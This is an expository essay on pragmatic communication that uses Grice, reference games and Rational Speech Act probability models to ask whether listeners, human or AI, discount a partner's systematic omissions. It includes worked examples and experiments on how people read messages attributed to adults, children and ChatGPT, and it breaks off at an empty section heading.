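# Whether people and AI agents discount a partner's systematic communication errors

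## What systematic communication errors are and what it means to discount them

A communication error is systematic when a speaker keeps making it in the same part of the message, so that a listener who notices the pattern knows which part to doubt. For example, a builder assembles small structures from coloured blocks by following a partner's written instructions. The partner asks for a green block on top of the green block already there, then tells the builder to "stack 3 blocks" to the left without giving a colour. The builder uses green, the only colour mentioned so far, but the stack should have been red. A few instructions later the partner leaves out a colour again, and the builder again uses the colour just mentioned and gets it wrong. Everything the partner did write was correct, including the number of blocks in the stack and its position.

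The instruction comes from *The Dynamics of Pragmatics* (Mayn, 2026), a doctoral thesis on how listeners adjust to individual speakers. The builder could now stop trusting guesses about missing colours but keep trusting every colour, number and position that the partner states. Or the builder could conclude that the partner is generally bad at giving instructions and start to doubt the numbers too. The partner and the builder may each be a person or an AI system. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) adapts the same building game for language models, which are AI systems that read and write text.

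### What the partner said and what the builder added

The literal content of a message is what the speaker states explicitly, here "three blocks, to the left". A pragmatic inference is what the listener adds to that by assuming that the speaker is being helpful in context, here "green". An instruction is fully specified if it includes every detail the builder needs, and underspecified if it omits any.

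The standard explanation for why people add anything at all goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, who proposed that people in conversation follow a cooperative principle. As quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005), it says that speakers should make their contribution "such as is required" by "the accepted purpose or direction of the talk exchange". Grice divided the principle into four kinds of maxim: quantity (be as informative as the purpose requires, and no more), quality (try to say what is true), relation (be relevant) and manner (be clear). He thought the same expectations apply outside language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* illustrates this with a helper on a building site, who hands over a hammer rather than a tennis racket, provides enough nails for the job, chooses straight ones, and doesn't dawdle.

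Grice also described how a hearer infers the extra meaning from the words. The builder reasons roughly as follows. The partner asked for three blocks without giving a colour, but knows that the builder needs one. If the partner is cooperating, the builder must be able to work out the colour without being told. Green is the only colour either of them can see, and the partner has done nothing to stop the builder from concluding that green is meant. So the partner means green. Listeners rarely go through these steps consciously, and the inference usually feels immediate.

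The inference to "green" depends on the premise that the partner is cooperating and is good at it. Without that premise, the builder can still conclude "three blocks", which never depended on it. Grice called this property of pragmatic inferences cancellability. In one of his examples, a driver is low on petrol and someone mentions a station around the corner, which suggests that the station is open. The speaker can cancel that suggestion without contradiction by adding "but I don't know whether it is open". But the speaker cannot deny that there is a station around the corner without taking back the original remark, because that is what the words themselves mean.

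An inference can also be cancelled without an added clause. *On explicatures, cancellability and cancellation* (Walczak, 2016) sets out Grice's distinction between explicit cancellation, where a speaker could add words that block the inference, and contextual cancellation, where the same words would not carry the inference in another situation. For example, someone who only wants to know where the nearest garage is will not take "there is a garage round the corner" to mean that they can get petrol there. The inference to green in the block instruction can be cancelled in both ways. "Stack three blocks to the left, and make them red" makes sense as an instruction, and if the only pile on the table were red, nobody would infer green.

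Grice defined implicature, his term for such suggestions, for statements, but the builder's partner is giving orders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts orders outside the strict definition while granting that they work in much the same way. A more serious worry is that the missing colour may be part of completing the instruction, as a hearer completes "the princess is late" with "for the party", rather than an extra message on top of it. The linguists Alessandro Capone and Noel Burton-Roberts have argued that nobody can cancel details of this kind, because a speaker who meant them cannot un-mean them. Walczak replies that cancellation is a test an analyst applies to a form of words, so what a particular speaker intended does not matter to it. That reply seems enough for the builder's case, since one can plainly say "stack three blocks" without meaning green ones.

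In the building game, the builder sees the intended structure after each attempt and learns that the usual inference tends to fail with this partner, even though nobody explicitly cancels it. Bila and colleagues describe the adaptation they look for as "selectively discounting contextual inferences while preserving literal content". This stretches Grice's idea slightly, since a partner who wanted red all along never implied green, and the builder is learning to stop drawing an inference. But the builder can still reject the inference and keep the literal content, because a picture of a red stack shows that "green" was wrong and "three" was right.

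### The reference game

Much of the research on such inferences uses a simpler set-up, the reference game. A speaker and a listener see the same few objects. The speaker has one in mind and must direct the listener to it by sending a single message from a short, fixed list that both can see. The listener then picks an object.

Suppose the objects are a red triangle, a blue triangle and a green circle, and the speaker can send "triangle", "circle", "blue" or "green", but not "red". The speaker sends "triangle", which literally fits two of the objects. But a speaker who wanted the blue triangle could have sent "blue", which fits only that object, while a speaker who wanted the red triangle had no better message than "triangle". So the listener has a reason to pick the red triangle.

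Whether this reasoning holds depends on the speaker. A pragmatic speaker leaves something unsaid only when the listener can work it out, and so would have sent "blue" for the blue triangle. A literal speaker makes true explicit statements but leaves gaps that the listener cannot safely fill. Such a speaker may well send "triangle" for the blue triangle, because it is true, and never notice the problem. Formal models treat these as two types of speaker and assume the listener is unsure which type they are dealing with. Mayn applies both labels to the building game, where the pragmatic speaker omits a colour or a height only if it matches the one just mentioned, and the literal speaker sometimes omits it when it does not match.

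The reference game is attractive because everyone knows what else the speaker could have said. In ordinary language the alternatives are practically endless, and Mayn concedes that this limits what the game can show about real conversation. The building game falls between the two. Its instructions are in English, but the colours and heights that a builder might get wrong are few enough to count.

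### Why a partner might keep getting it wrong

The builder has now put up several stacks in the wrong colour, and there are three possible explanations. The first is pragmatic unreliability, meaning that normal pragmatic inferences from the partner's messages tend to be wrong, perhaps because the partner is inattentive or doesn't see what the builder can and cannot work out. The second is general incompetence, meaning that the partner also tends to get explicit statements and the task itself wrong. The third is that the partner does not want to help.

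The explanations differ in what they predict about the next fully specified message. Suppose the partner writes, "Put two yellow blocks on top of the red stack." If the partner is only pragmatically unreliable, the builder has no more reason to doubt this message than if anyone else had written it, because it leaves no gap to fill. If the partner is generally incompetent, the number, the colour and the position are all open to question.

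Unwillingness is harder to discount, because it depends on the partner's scruples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that speakers often have goals at odds with their hearers'. In its example, a defendant is asked whether he was in the bank on the day of the robbery, and answers that he took his mother to the hospital that day. If he did both, he has misled the court without saying anything false. A hearer can safely believe the explicit details such a partner gives as long as the partner won't lie, but nothing is safe to believe from a partner who is prepared to.

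The builder already has some evidence for choosing between these, because every stated detail that proves correct counts against general incompetence. A partner who had a one in five chance of getting each detail wrong, independently of the others, would get ten in a row right only about 11 percent of the time (0.8 to the tenth power) and twenty in a row about 1 percent of the time. So if the partner's numbers have repeatedly been right, a builder who starts to doubt them because the colours keep being wrong is ignoring much of the evidence.

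That record is much less useful for telling a careless partner from one who misleads on purpose, since both may say only true things. The results of the omissions help more, because a careless partner will sometimes leave out a colour that happens to be the expected one, which someone trying to mislead has no reason to do. Mayn and Bila and colleagues both made the usual inference correct for some of the literal speaker's underspecified instructions so that the speaker would not seem deliberately uncooperative.

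Some omissions are not faults. In course notes on Grice, Cohen (2008) lists several ways in which a speaker can fail to fulfil a maxim, and only one of them, the quiet violation, is likely to leave the listener with a false belief. A speaker can also opt out openly ("I can't tell you the colour"), so the listener knows that there is nothing to infer. Two maxims can also clash, as in Grice's example of someone who is asked where a friend lives and answers "somewhere in the South of France" because a more precise answer would be a guess. In the building game the instructor has supposedly seen the finished structure, so ignorance can't explain an omission. In other settings it often can, and then the omission comes from a gap in what the partner knows, not from a fault in how the partner communicates.

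### Systematic and random errors

One way to define "systematic" more exactly is to track two error rates for a partner: how often stated details are wrong, and how often details that a listener would normally infer are wrong. If errors are random with respect to this distinction, the two rates are equal. The listener then can't tell from a message which part is more likely to be wrong, and can only lower confidence in all of it by the same amount. In the opening case, the partner's stated details are never wrong, but the inferred details often are. The error is systematic because the builder can predict where it will occur from a visible feature of the message, the missing colour.

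The builder still cannot correct the error. Someone who knows that a clock always runs five minutes fast can subtract five minutes, but the missing colour allows no such correction. The builder learns that green is unlikely to be right, but not which other colour to use. If every stack of unstated height turned out one block taller than the last, the builder could learn the rule and add a block each time, and the two partners would have a workable private code. Bila and colleagues mention that their design was meant to prevent partners from inventing such rules. These rules would spoil the test, because the builder would no longer need to discount anything.

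### Trust, reliance and what the builder can do

Trust here means how strongly the builder believes that the partner's contribution is right, measured for instance by a confidence rating after each structure. Reliance means acting on the contribution. Neither can be safely inferred from the other. Suppose there are five colours and the builder expects green. When this partner omits the colour, the expected colour is right a third of the time, and otherwise the other four are equally likely. Green then has a one in three chance of being right and each other colour has a one in six chance, so green is probably wrong but still the best single guess. A builder who understands the partner perfectly will keep building green stacks with much less confidence, and anyone who looked only at the stacks would conclude that the builder had learned nothing.

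Conversely, someone may trust a partner almost completely but still check an instruction because a mistake would have serious consequences. Mayn cites a related argument by the linguists Ciyang Qing and Michael Franke that making people choose one object measures how they act, while letting them divide points among several objects comes closer to measuring what they believe. Bila and colleagues use both kinds of measure, with confidence ratings in one experiment and clarification questions that carry a points penalty in the other.

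The builder could respond in three ways. The first is to keep making the same inferences with the same confidence, which is reasonable after one wrong colour, since anybody can slip once, but hard to defend after six. The second is selective discounting, which means lowering trust only in the kind of message that has proved unreliable. The builder then doubts guesses about unstated colours but still takes "two yellow blocks" at face value. This response fits pragmatic unreliability. The third is spillover, in which the doubt spreads to the partner's sound messages and the builder begins to second-guess instructions that have never been wrong. Spillover wastes good information if the partner is only careless about omissions, but it is sensible caution if general incompetence or dishonesty is still a real possibility.

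The builder can also ask. Mayn draws on work on dialogue which holds that people request clarification when they are not certain enough to act. Asking can accompany selective discounting, and the question shows what the builder doubts. A builder who asks "What colour?" is seeking information the partner left out, while one who asks "Did you really mean three?" is doubting something the partner did say, which is spillover. Asking helps only if the partner knows the answer and is willing to give it, so it works well against carelessness but poorly against ignorance or ill will. It also takes time, which is wasted with a pragmatic speaker, whose omissions the builder could have filled in anyway. Calibrated reliance means relying, checking or asking to the degree that the evidence and the drawbacks of each justify. A builder with two partners may therefore need to question one of them often and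 the other hardly at all.

Doing that requires the builder to treat the two partners separately. Expectations learned with one partner can affect how the builder treats the next, which is called carry-over here. Some carry-over is reasonable, because meeting a careless instructor may be how the builder first learns that such instructors exist. But the second partner has not yet left out anything that mattered, so the builder has no direct evidence that this partner is careless.

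## A probability model for learning how a partner communicates

A listener who treats two partners differently needs some estimate of how each chooses words. The Rational Speech Act (RSA) framework expresses such estimates as probabilities. The psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced the basic version in 2012, and *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) explains it step by step. In RSA, listeners interpret a message by reasoning about how a speaker would have chosen it, and speakers choose a message by reasoning about how a listener would interpret it. So that this reasoning doesn't go on forever, it starts from an imaginary listener who doesn't think about the speaker.

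The earlier reference game is small enough to work through by hand. It has a red triangle, a blue triangle and a green circle, and there is a message for every colour and shape except "red".

### Literal listener, literal speaker, pragmatic speaker

The imaginary starting point is the literal listener, L0, who rules out every object that the message doesn't fit and otherwise keeps whatever expectations were there before:

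P_L0(object | message) ∝ P(object) × (1 if the message is true of the object, 0 if not)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so the listener calculates the right-hand side for each object and rescales the results to add up to one. If all three objects are equally likely beforehand, L0 assigns a probability of 1/2 to each triangle after hearing "triangle", and a probability of 1 to the blue object after hearing "blue".

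The literal speaker, S0, picks at random among the true messages. For the red triangle, S0 always sends "triangle", since "red" isn't on the list. For the blue triangle, S0 sends "triangle" half the time and "blue" half the time.

The pragmatic speaker, S1, thinks about what L0 would make of each message:

P_S1(message | object) ∝ exp(α × (log P_L0(object | message) − cost))

The cost term covers effort, such as the length of a word, and researchers often set it to zero. The number α determines how strongly the speaker favors the best message. Without costs, the speaker scores each message by L0's probability raised to the power α. For the blue triangle, "blue" scores 1 and "triangle" scores (1/2)^α, so a speaker with α = 1 sends "triangle" a third of the time, and one with α = 5 sends it about 3 percent of the time. As α increases, the probability of sending the ambiguous message approaches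 zero. At α = 0, the speaker ignores the listener and behaves like S0.

Scontras and colleagues show that this formula contains three of Grice's four maxims. When all the objects are equally expected, it splits into a factor for truth (quality), a factor that is larger the fewer objects the message fits (quantity), and a factor that falls with the message's cost (manner). Raising α strengthens the last two but doesn't change the first, because a false message already has a probability of zero. Even a very careless speaker in this model therefore never says anything false, so the literal speaker's explicit statements are safe to believe.

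The pragmatic listener then works backwards from the speaker to the object:

P(object | message) ∝ P(object) × P_S1(message | object)

With α = 1, a speaker sends "triangle" every time for the red triangle and a third of the time for the blue one, so a listener who hears "triangle" gives the red triangle a probability of 1/(1 + 1/3), or 3/4. This probability depends heavily on which messages are available. Scontras and colleagues use a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, with a word for every colour and shape. A listener who hears "blue" there gives the blue square a probability of only 0.6, because a speaker who meant the blue square would have said "square" half the time.

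In the first test of the model, its predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with people's judgements. According to Mayn, Sikos and colleagues later noticed that only about 17 percent of the contexts in that test required any pragmatic reasoning. In their own experiments, a simpler model using literal meaning and how much each object stands out predicted people's answers equally well and sometimes better. The two models' predictions differ on the ambiguous messages, so a good overall fit is weak evidence that people reason as the first model describes.

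### A listener who is unsure about the speaker

The basic model takes for granted that the speaker is pragmatic. Mayn drops this assumption by giving the listener a weight, λ (lambda), for how far the speaker is pragmatic as opposed to literal. The speaker that the listener has in mind is a mixture:

S(message | object, λ) = λ × S1(message | object) + (1 − λ) × S0(message | object)

S1 here is the ideal version, with unlimited α. The listener is sure that the speaker is pragmatic at λ = 1 and literal at λ = 0. The weight can reflect what the listener knows before the first message. Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2025), in *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, compared messages supposedly sent by an adult with messages supposedly sent by a four-year-old. A listener who doubts that small children plan their messages would give the child a lower λ.

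Suppose "triangle" arrives. Both kinds of speaker always send it for the red triangle, so the mixture gives it a probability of λ + (1 − λ) = 1. For the blue triangle, S1 never sends it and S0 sends it half the time, which gives (1 − λ)/2. If the two triangles were equally likely to begin with, then

P(red triangle | "triangle", λ) = 1 / (1 + (1 − λ)/2) = 2/(3 − λ)

This is 1 at λ = 1, 0.8 at λ = 1/2 and 2/3 at λ = 0. It stays above 1/2 at λ = 0, even though the listener is then certain that the speaker chose blindly, because "red" was not an available message. Suppose a literal speaker has to indicate each triangle a hundred times. For the red one, they say "triangle" every time. For the blue one, they say "triangle" about fifty times and "blue" the other fifty. Of the roughly 150 "triangle" messages, 100 mean the red triangle, so the listener can favor it without assuming that the speaker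 is being helpful.

The 2/3 assumes that the triangles are equally likely. In general, the odds in favour of the red triangle after the message are the odds before it multiplied by 2/(1 − λ). Mayn, Duff and colleagues, in *People do not engage in ad-hoc reasoning about alternative messages*, discuss a listener who assumes that speakers refer more often to objects with more available descriptions. The blue triangle has two and the red triangle has one, so the odds in favour of red start at 1 to 2, and hearing "triangle" from a literal speaker makes them even. A listener who answers "fifty-fifty" may therefore have reasoned correctly from a different assumption, although the authors think it unlikely that most people make such a complicated one.

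### Learning from a misleading message

λ has so far been a fixed number. To learn about a particular partner, the listener needs a range of possible values with a probability for each, and a rule for revising them after every message. Mayn uses a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a number between 0 and 1. Its two parameters, a and b, make the probability of each value proportional to λ^(a−1) × (1 − λ)^(b−1), with a mean of a/(a + b). Beta(1,1) is flat, and Beta(6,1) leans moderately towards a pragmatic speaker, with a mean of 6/7, or 0.86. Beta(6,1) was also the starting point that best described about half of the participants to whom Mayn fitted the model.

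Now the speaker sends "triangle", the listener picks the red one, and the speaker turns out to have meant the blue one. A speaker with weight λ sends "triangle" for the blue triangle with probability (1 − λ)/2. By Bayes' rule, the listener multiplies the old probability of each λ by that number. The factor 1/2 is the same for every λ and cancels in the rescaling, so λ^5 becomes λ^5 × (1 − λ), which is Beta(6,2). Each further misleading message adds one to the second parameter.

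| Misleading messages so far | Belief about λ | Mean of λ | Probability of red triangle at next "triangle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Beta(6,1) | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 1 | Beta(6,2) | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 8 | Beta(6,9) | 0.40 | 0.77 |

The last column gives 2/(3 − λ) evaluated at the mean of λ. This is exact because the mixture is linear in λ, so a listener who averages over every possible λ before interpreting the message gets the same answer.

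The listener's belief about the speaker drops by more than half over the eight messages, but the probability of the red triangle falls only from 0.93 to 0.77. That probability can never fall below 2/3, so the red triangle remains the best choice throughout, and learning changes only the listener's confidence in it.

The speed of learning depends entirely on the starting belief. After eight misleading messages, a listener who started with a flat Beta(1,1) has a mean of 0.10, while one who started with Beta(51,1) still has a mean of 0.85. Mayn points out that the model has no separate setting for how fast someone learns. It therefore can't distinguish a listener who noticed every error but had a strong starting belief from one who was slow to take the errors in.

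The listener's belief in a pragmatic speaker declines gradually only because the Beta distribution allows for speakers who choose some messages with care and others at random. If a speaker had to be wholly literal or wholly pragmatic, one misleading message would reduce that belief to zero, because the ideal S1 never sends one. λ is therefore better understood as an estimate of how often this partner chooses messages with care.

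The model also lets beliefs about one speaker carry over to the next. Before a second speaker sends any messages, the listener's belief about them is a blend of the original belief and the belief reached with the first speaker, and a number β sets the share of the latter. With β = 0, the mean for the second speaker starts at the original 0.86. With β = 0.8 and a first speaker who left the mean at 0.40, it starts at 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.86, or about 0.49.

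### Judging the speaker's choice or one's own guess

The updates above depend on how likely the speaker was to choose this message for this object. The likelihood (the probability that a given λ assigns to what happened) is the speaker mixture, S(message | object, λ). Most earlier models of this kind of adaptation work the same way.

Mayn considers an alternative in which listeners ask how likely they themselves were to choose the right object. The likelihood is then the probability of that object under the listener's own interpretation, P(object | message, λ). For a misleading "triangle" that is 1 − 2/(3 − λ), or (1 − λ)/(3 − λ), which also favours low values of λ. The two rules differ on messages that don't mislead. Each mean in the table is the listener's mean after one such message, starting from Beta(6,1), whose mean is 0.857.

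| Message and object | Likelihood from the speaker's choice | Mean of λ | Likelihood from one's own interpretation | Mean of λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "triangle", blue triangle | (1 − λ)/2 | 0.750 | (1 − λ)/(3 − λ) | 0.759 |
| "triangle", red triangle | 1 | 0.857 | 2/(3 − λ) | 0.864 |
| "blue", blue triangle | (1 + λ)/2 | 0.865 | 1 | 0.857 |
| "green", green circle | 1/2 | 0.857 | 1 | 0.857 |

When "triangle" turns out to mean the red triangle, the speaker had no other true message to send, so the choice reveals nothing about the speaker. But the listener had to guess between two triangles, and guessing right feels like a success for the partnership. When the speaker sends "blue" for the blue triangle, the choice is a small sign of care, because the speaker could have sent the ambiguous "triangle" instead. But the listener had nothing to work out, since only one object was blue.

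Judging the speaker's choice is the correct use of Bayes' rule. Literal speakers send "triangle" more often than pragmatic ones, so receiving that ambiguous message is slight evidence for a literal speaker. Learning that it meant the red triangle is slight evidence for a pragmatic one. The two pieces of evidence cancel exactly, because the probability of receiving "triangle", (3 − λ)/6, times the probability that it then means the red triangle, 2/(3 − λ), is 1/3 whatever λ is. A listener who judges only the outcome of the guess counts the second piece of evidence but not the first.

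Over a whole game these small differences add up. In the experiment Naszádi, Mayn and colleagues describe in *Listeners Adapt to Speakers' Pragmatic Competence*, each partner sends 24 ambiguous messages, and eight of the literal partner's are misleading. Each partner also sends a few unambiguous messages, including three of the "blue" kind. Starting from Beta(6,1), a listener who judges the literal partner's choices ends with a mean λ of about 0.43. A listener who judges their own guesses ends at about 0.55, because the 16 lucky guesses raise the estimate. With the pragmatic partner, the figures are 0.88 and 0.94. People who judge their own guesses should therefore be slower to lose confidence in a literal partner and quicker to gain confidence in a pragmatic one. Mayn found that confidence rose after correctly guessed ambiguous messages and found no extra rise after the "blue" kind. This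 supports learning from one's own guesses, though three "blue" trials per partner gave people little chance to learn from the partner's choices.

### Adding general competence

λ only describes how a partner chooses among true messages. It has no room for a partner who gets the explicit statements wrong, so a listener using this model could never come to doubt them. To ask whether such doubts are reasonable, the model needs a second unknown for general competence.

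Earlier work has separated the reasons why a source may be unhelpful. *Social Inference May Guide Early Lexical Learning*, a modelling paper on how infants learn words, builds on work by Shafto and colleagues and lets speakers differ in how much they know depending on their group. It leaves out knowledgeable informants who deceive on purpose, to keep the learner's problem manageable. In *Mechanisms of mistrust*, by Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025), participants had to work out whether a source was lying or reporting with a bias, sometimes with little feedback.

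This example calculation uses invented success rates. The partner may be pragmatically unreliable, in which case following their messages gives the right result for 98 percent of fully specified messages but only a third of underspecified ones. Or the partner may be generally incompetent, in which case following their messages gives the right result 60 percent of the time for both kinds. The listener sees eight fully specified messages and twelve underspecified ones, the same numbers that Mayn's builders received from the literal partner. All eight fully specified messages turn out right, as do four of the underspecified ones.

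Each correct fully specified message multiplies the odds that the partner is pragmatically unreliable by 0.98/0.60, or 1.63, so eight of them multiply the odds by 1.63^8, or about 51. Each failed underspecified message multiplies the odds by (2/3)/0.40, or 1.67, but each successful one multiplies them by (1/3)/0.60, or 0.56. Eight failures and four successes together multiply the odds by only about 5.7. If the listener initially thought both kinds of partner equally likely, the final odds are about 290 to 1 in favour of pragmatic unreliability.

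The eight fully specified messages provide far more evidence than the twelve with something missing, because the two hypotheses make very different predictions about fully specified messages, while both predict frequent failures when something is missing. A single error in a fully specified message would also be strong evidence of general incompetence. Such an error is 20 times as likely from the generally incompetent partner (0.40 against 0.02), so if seven of the eight were right, those messages alone would give odds of only about 1.6 to 1 against general incompetence.

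If the partner never sends a fully specified message, only the factor of 5.7 remains, and it depends on assuming that a generally incompetent partner is right 60 percent of the time. If a generally incompetent partner were instead right a third of the time on everything, both kinds of partner would be equally likely to get an underspecified message right, and no number of these messages would help the listener tell which kind this is. Eight correct fully specified messages would then count against general incompetence by about 5,600 to 1.

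Some spillover is sensible early on, but it should disappear as the partner's correct fully specified messages accumulate. Suppose a listener initially assigns a probability of 90 percent to an ordinary partner, who is right 98 percent of the time on all messages, and 5 percent each to the pragmatically unreliable partner and to one who is right a third of the time on all messages. The listener expects the next fully specified message to be right with a probability of 0.95. After the twelve underspecified messages, with eight failures, the ordinary partner is almost ruled out and the other two are equally likely, so this probability drops to 0.66. After eight correct fully specified messages, it rises to 0.98. A listener who still doubts such messages at the end either started with very pessimistic expectations or is not using the evidence.

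The illustration scores each message as either right or wrong. A builder who sees the finished structure can also check the details that an incomplete instruction did state, and so can learn to trust what a partner does say, even if the partner always leaves something out. The builder can't do this if the only feedback is "incorrect".

### Where the model falls short

The mixture assumes two types of speaker, but intermediate values of λ let it describe others too. In the triangle game, truthful speakers differ only in how often they send "triangle" for the blue triangle. A speaker with α = 1 does so a third of the time, exactly like a mixture with λ = 1/3, so the listener cannot tell them apart and does not need to. But no λ between 0 and 1 describes a speaker who does so more than half the time. A partner who wanted to mislead while saying only true things would send "triangle" for the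 blue triangle every time, and a listener restricted to these two types would conclude that the partner was merely careless.

The model also gives each speaker a single, fixed λ. A partner who is careful about heights but careless about colours would need two. Because updating multiplies the likelihoods, eight misleading messages have the same effect on the estimate of λ whether they came at the beginning or the end, so the estimate doesn't account for whether a partner has improved.

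The model also assumes that speaker and listener agree on what the words mean. *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024) reports simulations in which they don't quite agree, and even sophisticated pragmatic listeners do significantly better when the speaker uses explicit, literal language. A missed inference may then come from a difference in vocabulary, but fitting λ would wrongly count it as carelessness.

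The model also assumes that two skills go together, though people may be better at one than the other. Mayn, Duff and colleagues point out that any RSA listener above L0 both considers the kind of speaker and weighs the alternative messages correctly. No value of λ produces a listener who recognises a literal speaker and then splits the probability evenly between the two triangles, as most people in their experiment did. Mayn suggests treating the listener as a mixture as well, so that a careless partner can lead someone to stop reasoning about alternatives.

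The figure of 2/3 from the triangle game doesn't carry over to the building game. Mayn proposes extending the model there by starting with two alternatives, an instruction that leaves out the detail and one that states it. Suppose there are five equally likely colours, a pragmatic speaker leaves out the colour only when it matches the last one mentioned, and a literal speaker leaves it out half the time regardless of the colour. When the colour is missing, the probability that it is the expected one is (1 + λ)/(5 − 3λ). That is 1 for a pragmatic speaker, as before, but only 1/5 for a literal one, the same as picking at random. Trusting a literal speaker's omissions is therefore much more likely to mislead a builder than a player of the reference game.

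## What people expect of human and AI speakers before any feedback

In the previous section's model, the listener starts with a belief about how carefully the speaker chooses messages, and that belief largely determines how fast the listener learns. Before any errors occur, the listener may know only that the partner is an adult, a child or a chatbot. To test how much the type of partner matters, researchers show people identical messages and change only who supposedly sent them.

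### Identical messages from an adult, a child and ChatGPT

In their experiments on adult and child speakers, Mayn and colleagues used a reference game with no message for "square" or "blue". For example, participants might see a red square, a red triangle and a green circle, and receive the message "red". A sender who meant the triangle could have sent "triangle", so a helpful sender probably meant the square. Participants divided 100 points among the three objects according to how likely each one was. They did this 24 times, eight of them with an ambiguous message like "red", and then explained one of their answers in writing.

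In the first experiment, with 79 people, the pragmatic answer (here the square) averaged 70.8 points when the sender was supposedly an adult and 57.3 when it was a four-year-old. But in the cover story the children were choosing messages for an alien, so participants may have been making allowances for it. The second experiment, with 160 people, replaced the alien with a photograph of a four-year-old, and the averages were 70.7 and 62.2. The researchers had also tried a version with neither the alien nor the photograph, where the difference was too small to establish. People may know that small children communicate less carefully, but they seem to need a vivid reminder to use that knowledge.

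In *Capable but not cooperative?*, Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2024) told 40 other participants that ChatGPT had chosen the messages. They collected the data in November 2023 and named the system as ChatGPT 3.5. Because ChatGPT 3.5 accepted only text, they showed participants a written version of the sender's task next to the pictures to make the story believable. These participants gave the pragmatic answer 60.4 points on average.

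| Supposed sender | Participants | Mean points for the pragmatic answer | Reasoned about other possible messages | Guessed between two objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80 | 70.7 | 48% | 41% |
| Four-year-old | 80 | 62.2 | 34% | 44% |
| ChatGPT | 40 | 60.4 | 28% | 50% |

The last two columns come from participants' written explanations. The researchers assigned people at random to the adult or the child but recruited the ChatGPT group separately, so comparisons with ChatGPT are weaker. Still, ChatGPT scored below both adult groups. The 2024 paper, which used the alien version, found that people read ChatGPT's messages somewhat more pragmatically than a child's. Mayn later used the photograph version and found no reliable difference between ChatGPT and the child.

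Participants hardly doubted messages that fitted only one object, whoever had supposedly sent them. The regression for the second experiment implies a gap between adult and child of about 7.5 points on ambiguous messages and 0.1 on unambiguous ones. The gaps between the adult and ChatGPT are about 9 points and 0.6. So from the start, people seem to doubt that a child or a chatbot will choose the most helpful message, while still trusting that "red" refers to something red.

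The design may exaggerate this, however. The researchers replaced participants who gave the right object fewer than 80 points on average after an unambiguous message, because they had probably misunderstood the task or clicked at random. This rule would also remove anyone who seriously thought that a four-year-old might send false messages. In the second experiment, it removed twelve people from the child group and seven from the adult group.

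People also differed widely in their answers. About two in five people in the adult group said that they had guessed, and people who guessed gave the two matching objects about 50 points each. This lowered the group's average to 70.7, which would correspond to a λ of only 0.17, as if participants thought that other adults rarely choose their messages with care. Those who reasoned about the other possible messages gave the pragmatic answer 85 points for an adult and 76 for a child, which correspond to a λ of about 0.65 and 0.37. The few who explained their doubts usually blamed the adult's haste or inattention ("They may have rushed and not noticed") but questioned the child's ability.

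Even these values of λ are based on the assumption that people calculate correctly, and some didn't. Several participants estimated the percentage chance that the sender hadn't thought the message through, and gave the other object that many points. Suppose that chance is 25 percent and a thoughtless sender picks at random among the true messages. The other object should then get about 11 points, not 25, because even a thoughtless sender who meant the triangle would have sent "triangle" half the time. These participants were right to consider that the sender might be thoughtless, but they gave that possibility too much weight.

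### Capable, but perhaps not cooperative

After the game, Mayn and colleagues showed the ChatGPT group a problem in which a sender had to identify a green triangle. The word "triangle" also fitted a blue triangle, while "green" fitted only the target. Asked how ChatGPT would choose, 25 of the 40 participants described a process of elimination that led to "green". One of the other 15 wrote, "ChatGPT is a master at this". The researchers then explained why "green" was the better message and asked how likely ChatGPT was to be capable of such reasoning. The average answer was 4.05 out of 5. Most participants who chose the top rating had given the pragmatic answer few points in the game.

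One explanation is that people thought ChatGPT could choose the most helpful message but did not expect it to. Working out what a sender intended takes effort, and a listener may not bother if the sender doesn't seem to be trying to help. Mayn and colleagues support this with a 2023 experiment by Peña and colleagues, in which people paid less attention to a computer partner's point of view than to a human's. The difference disappeared when the researchers presented the computer as a collaborator with a shared goal.

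The other explanation is that some participants didn't understand the game until they read the solution in the questionnaire. They had split their points evenly because they hadn't seen the inference, and then assumed that ChatGPT would have found it. This probably accounts for many of the individual mismatches, since two in five people guessed even when the sender was an adult.

But late understanding can't be the full explanation. The 25 people who described elimination did so before they read the solution. Only 14 of the 40 had mentioned the sender's other options when explaining their own answers in the game, including three who doubted that ChatGPT would weigh them. At least 11 people therefore described the reasoning for ChatGPT without having reported it themselves, and looking at the problem from the sender's side may have been enough to prompt it. Late understanding also doesn't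 explain why ChatGPT scored lower than an adult, because both groups should contain about as many people who miss the inference. It could explain the difference only if people try less hard when the sender is a machine, which brings back the first explanation.

The case for the first explanation is also incomplete. The questionnaire asked whether ChatGPT was capable of choosing well, but not whether participants expected it to be helpful. The experiments with adult and child senders had no matching question about ability. If people would rate an adult at 4.8, ChatGPT's 4.05 is fairly low and consistent with how they played.

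Nobody seems to have published a direct replication with a newer system. Participants in 2023 rated how much experience they had with ChatGPT at only 2.1 out of 5, so regular users of current systems may well respond differently. The closest later evidence concerns irony. In *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (Rao, Wu and Cai, 2025), 59 Mandarin speakers read short dialogues, such as one in which someone says "I ate fried chicken all day today" and gets the reply "You ate so healthily!" Half of the participants believed the replies came from an AI companion, and half believed they came from a person.

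Participants later classified the mismatched replies. They took about 55 percent of the AI's replies as irony and about 39 percent as misunderstandings, compared with 70 percent and 15 percent of the person's. Irony was the most common reading for both, but people were much more likely to think the AI had made a mistake. This agrees with the ChatGPT result, although irony is a harder test than a missing detail, because the listener has to believe that the speaker said something false on purpose.

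People may also expect different kinds of mistakes from an AI than from a person. Rao and colleagues describe earlier brain recordings in which readers reacted less to nonsensical content, but more to grammatical errors, when they believed a language model had written the text. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) takes such recordings to mean that people expect a language model to write implausible things, but are also readier to correct its mistakes as they read. If so, a single starting level of trust can't describe what people expect of an AI, because they may doubt its facts while relying on its grammar.

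### Whether people adapt to a computer or expect it to adapt to them

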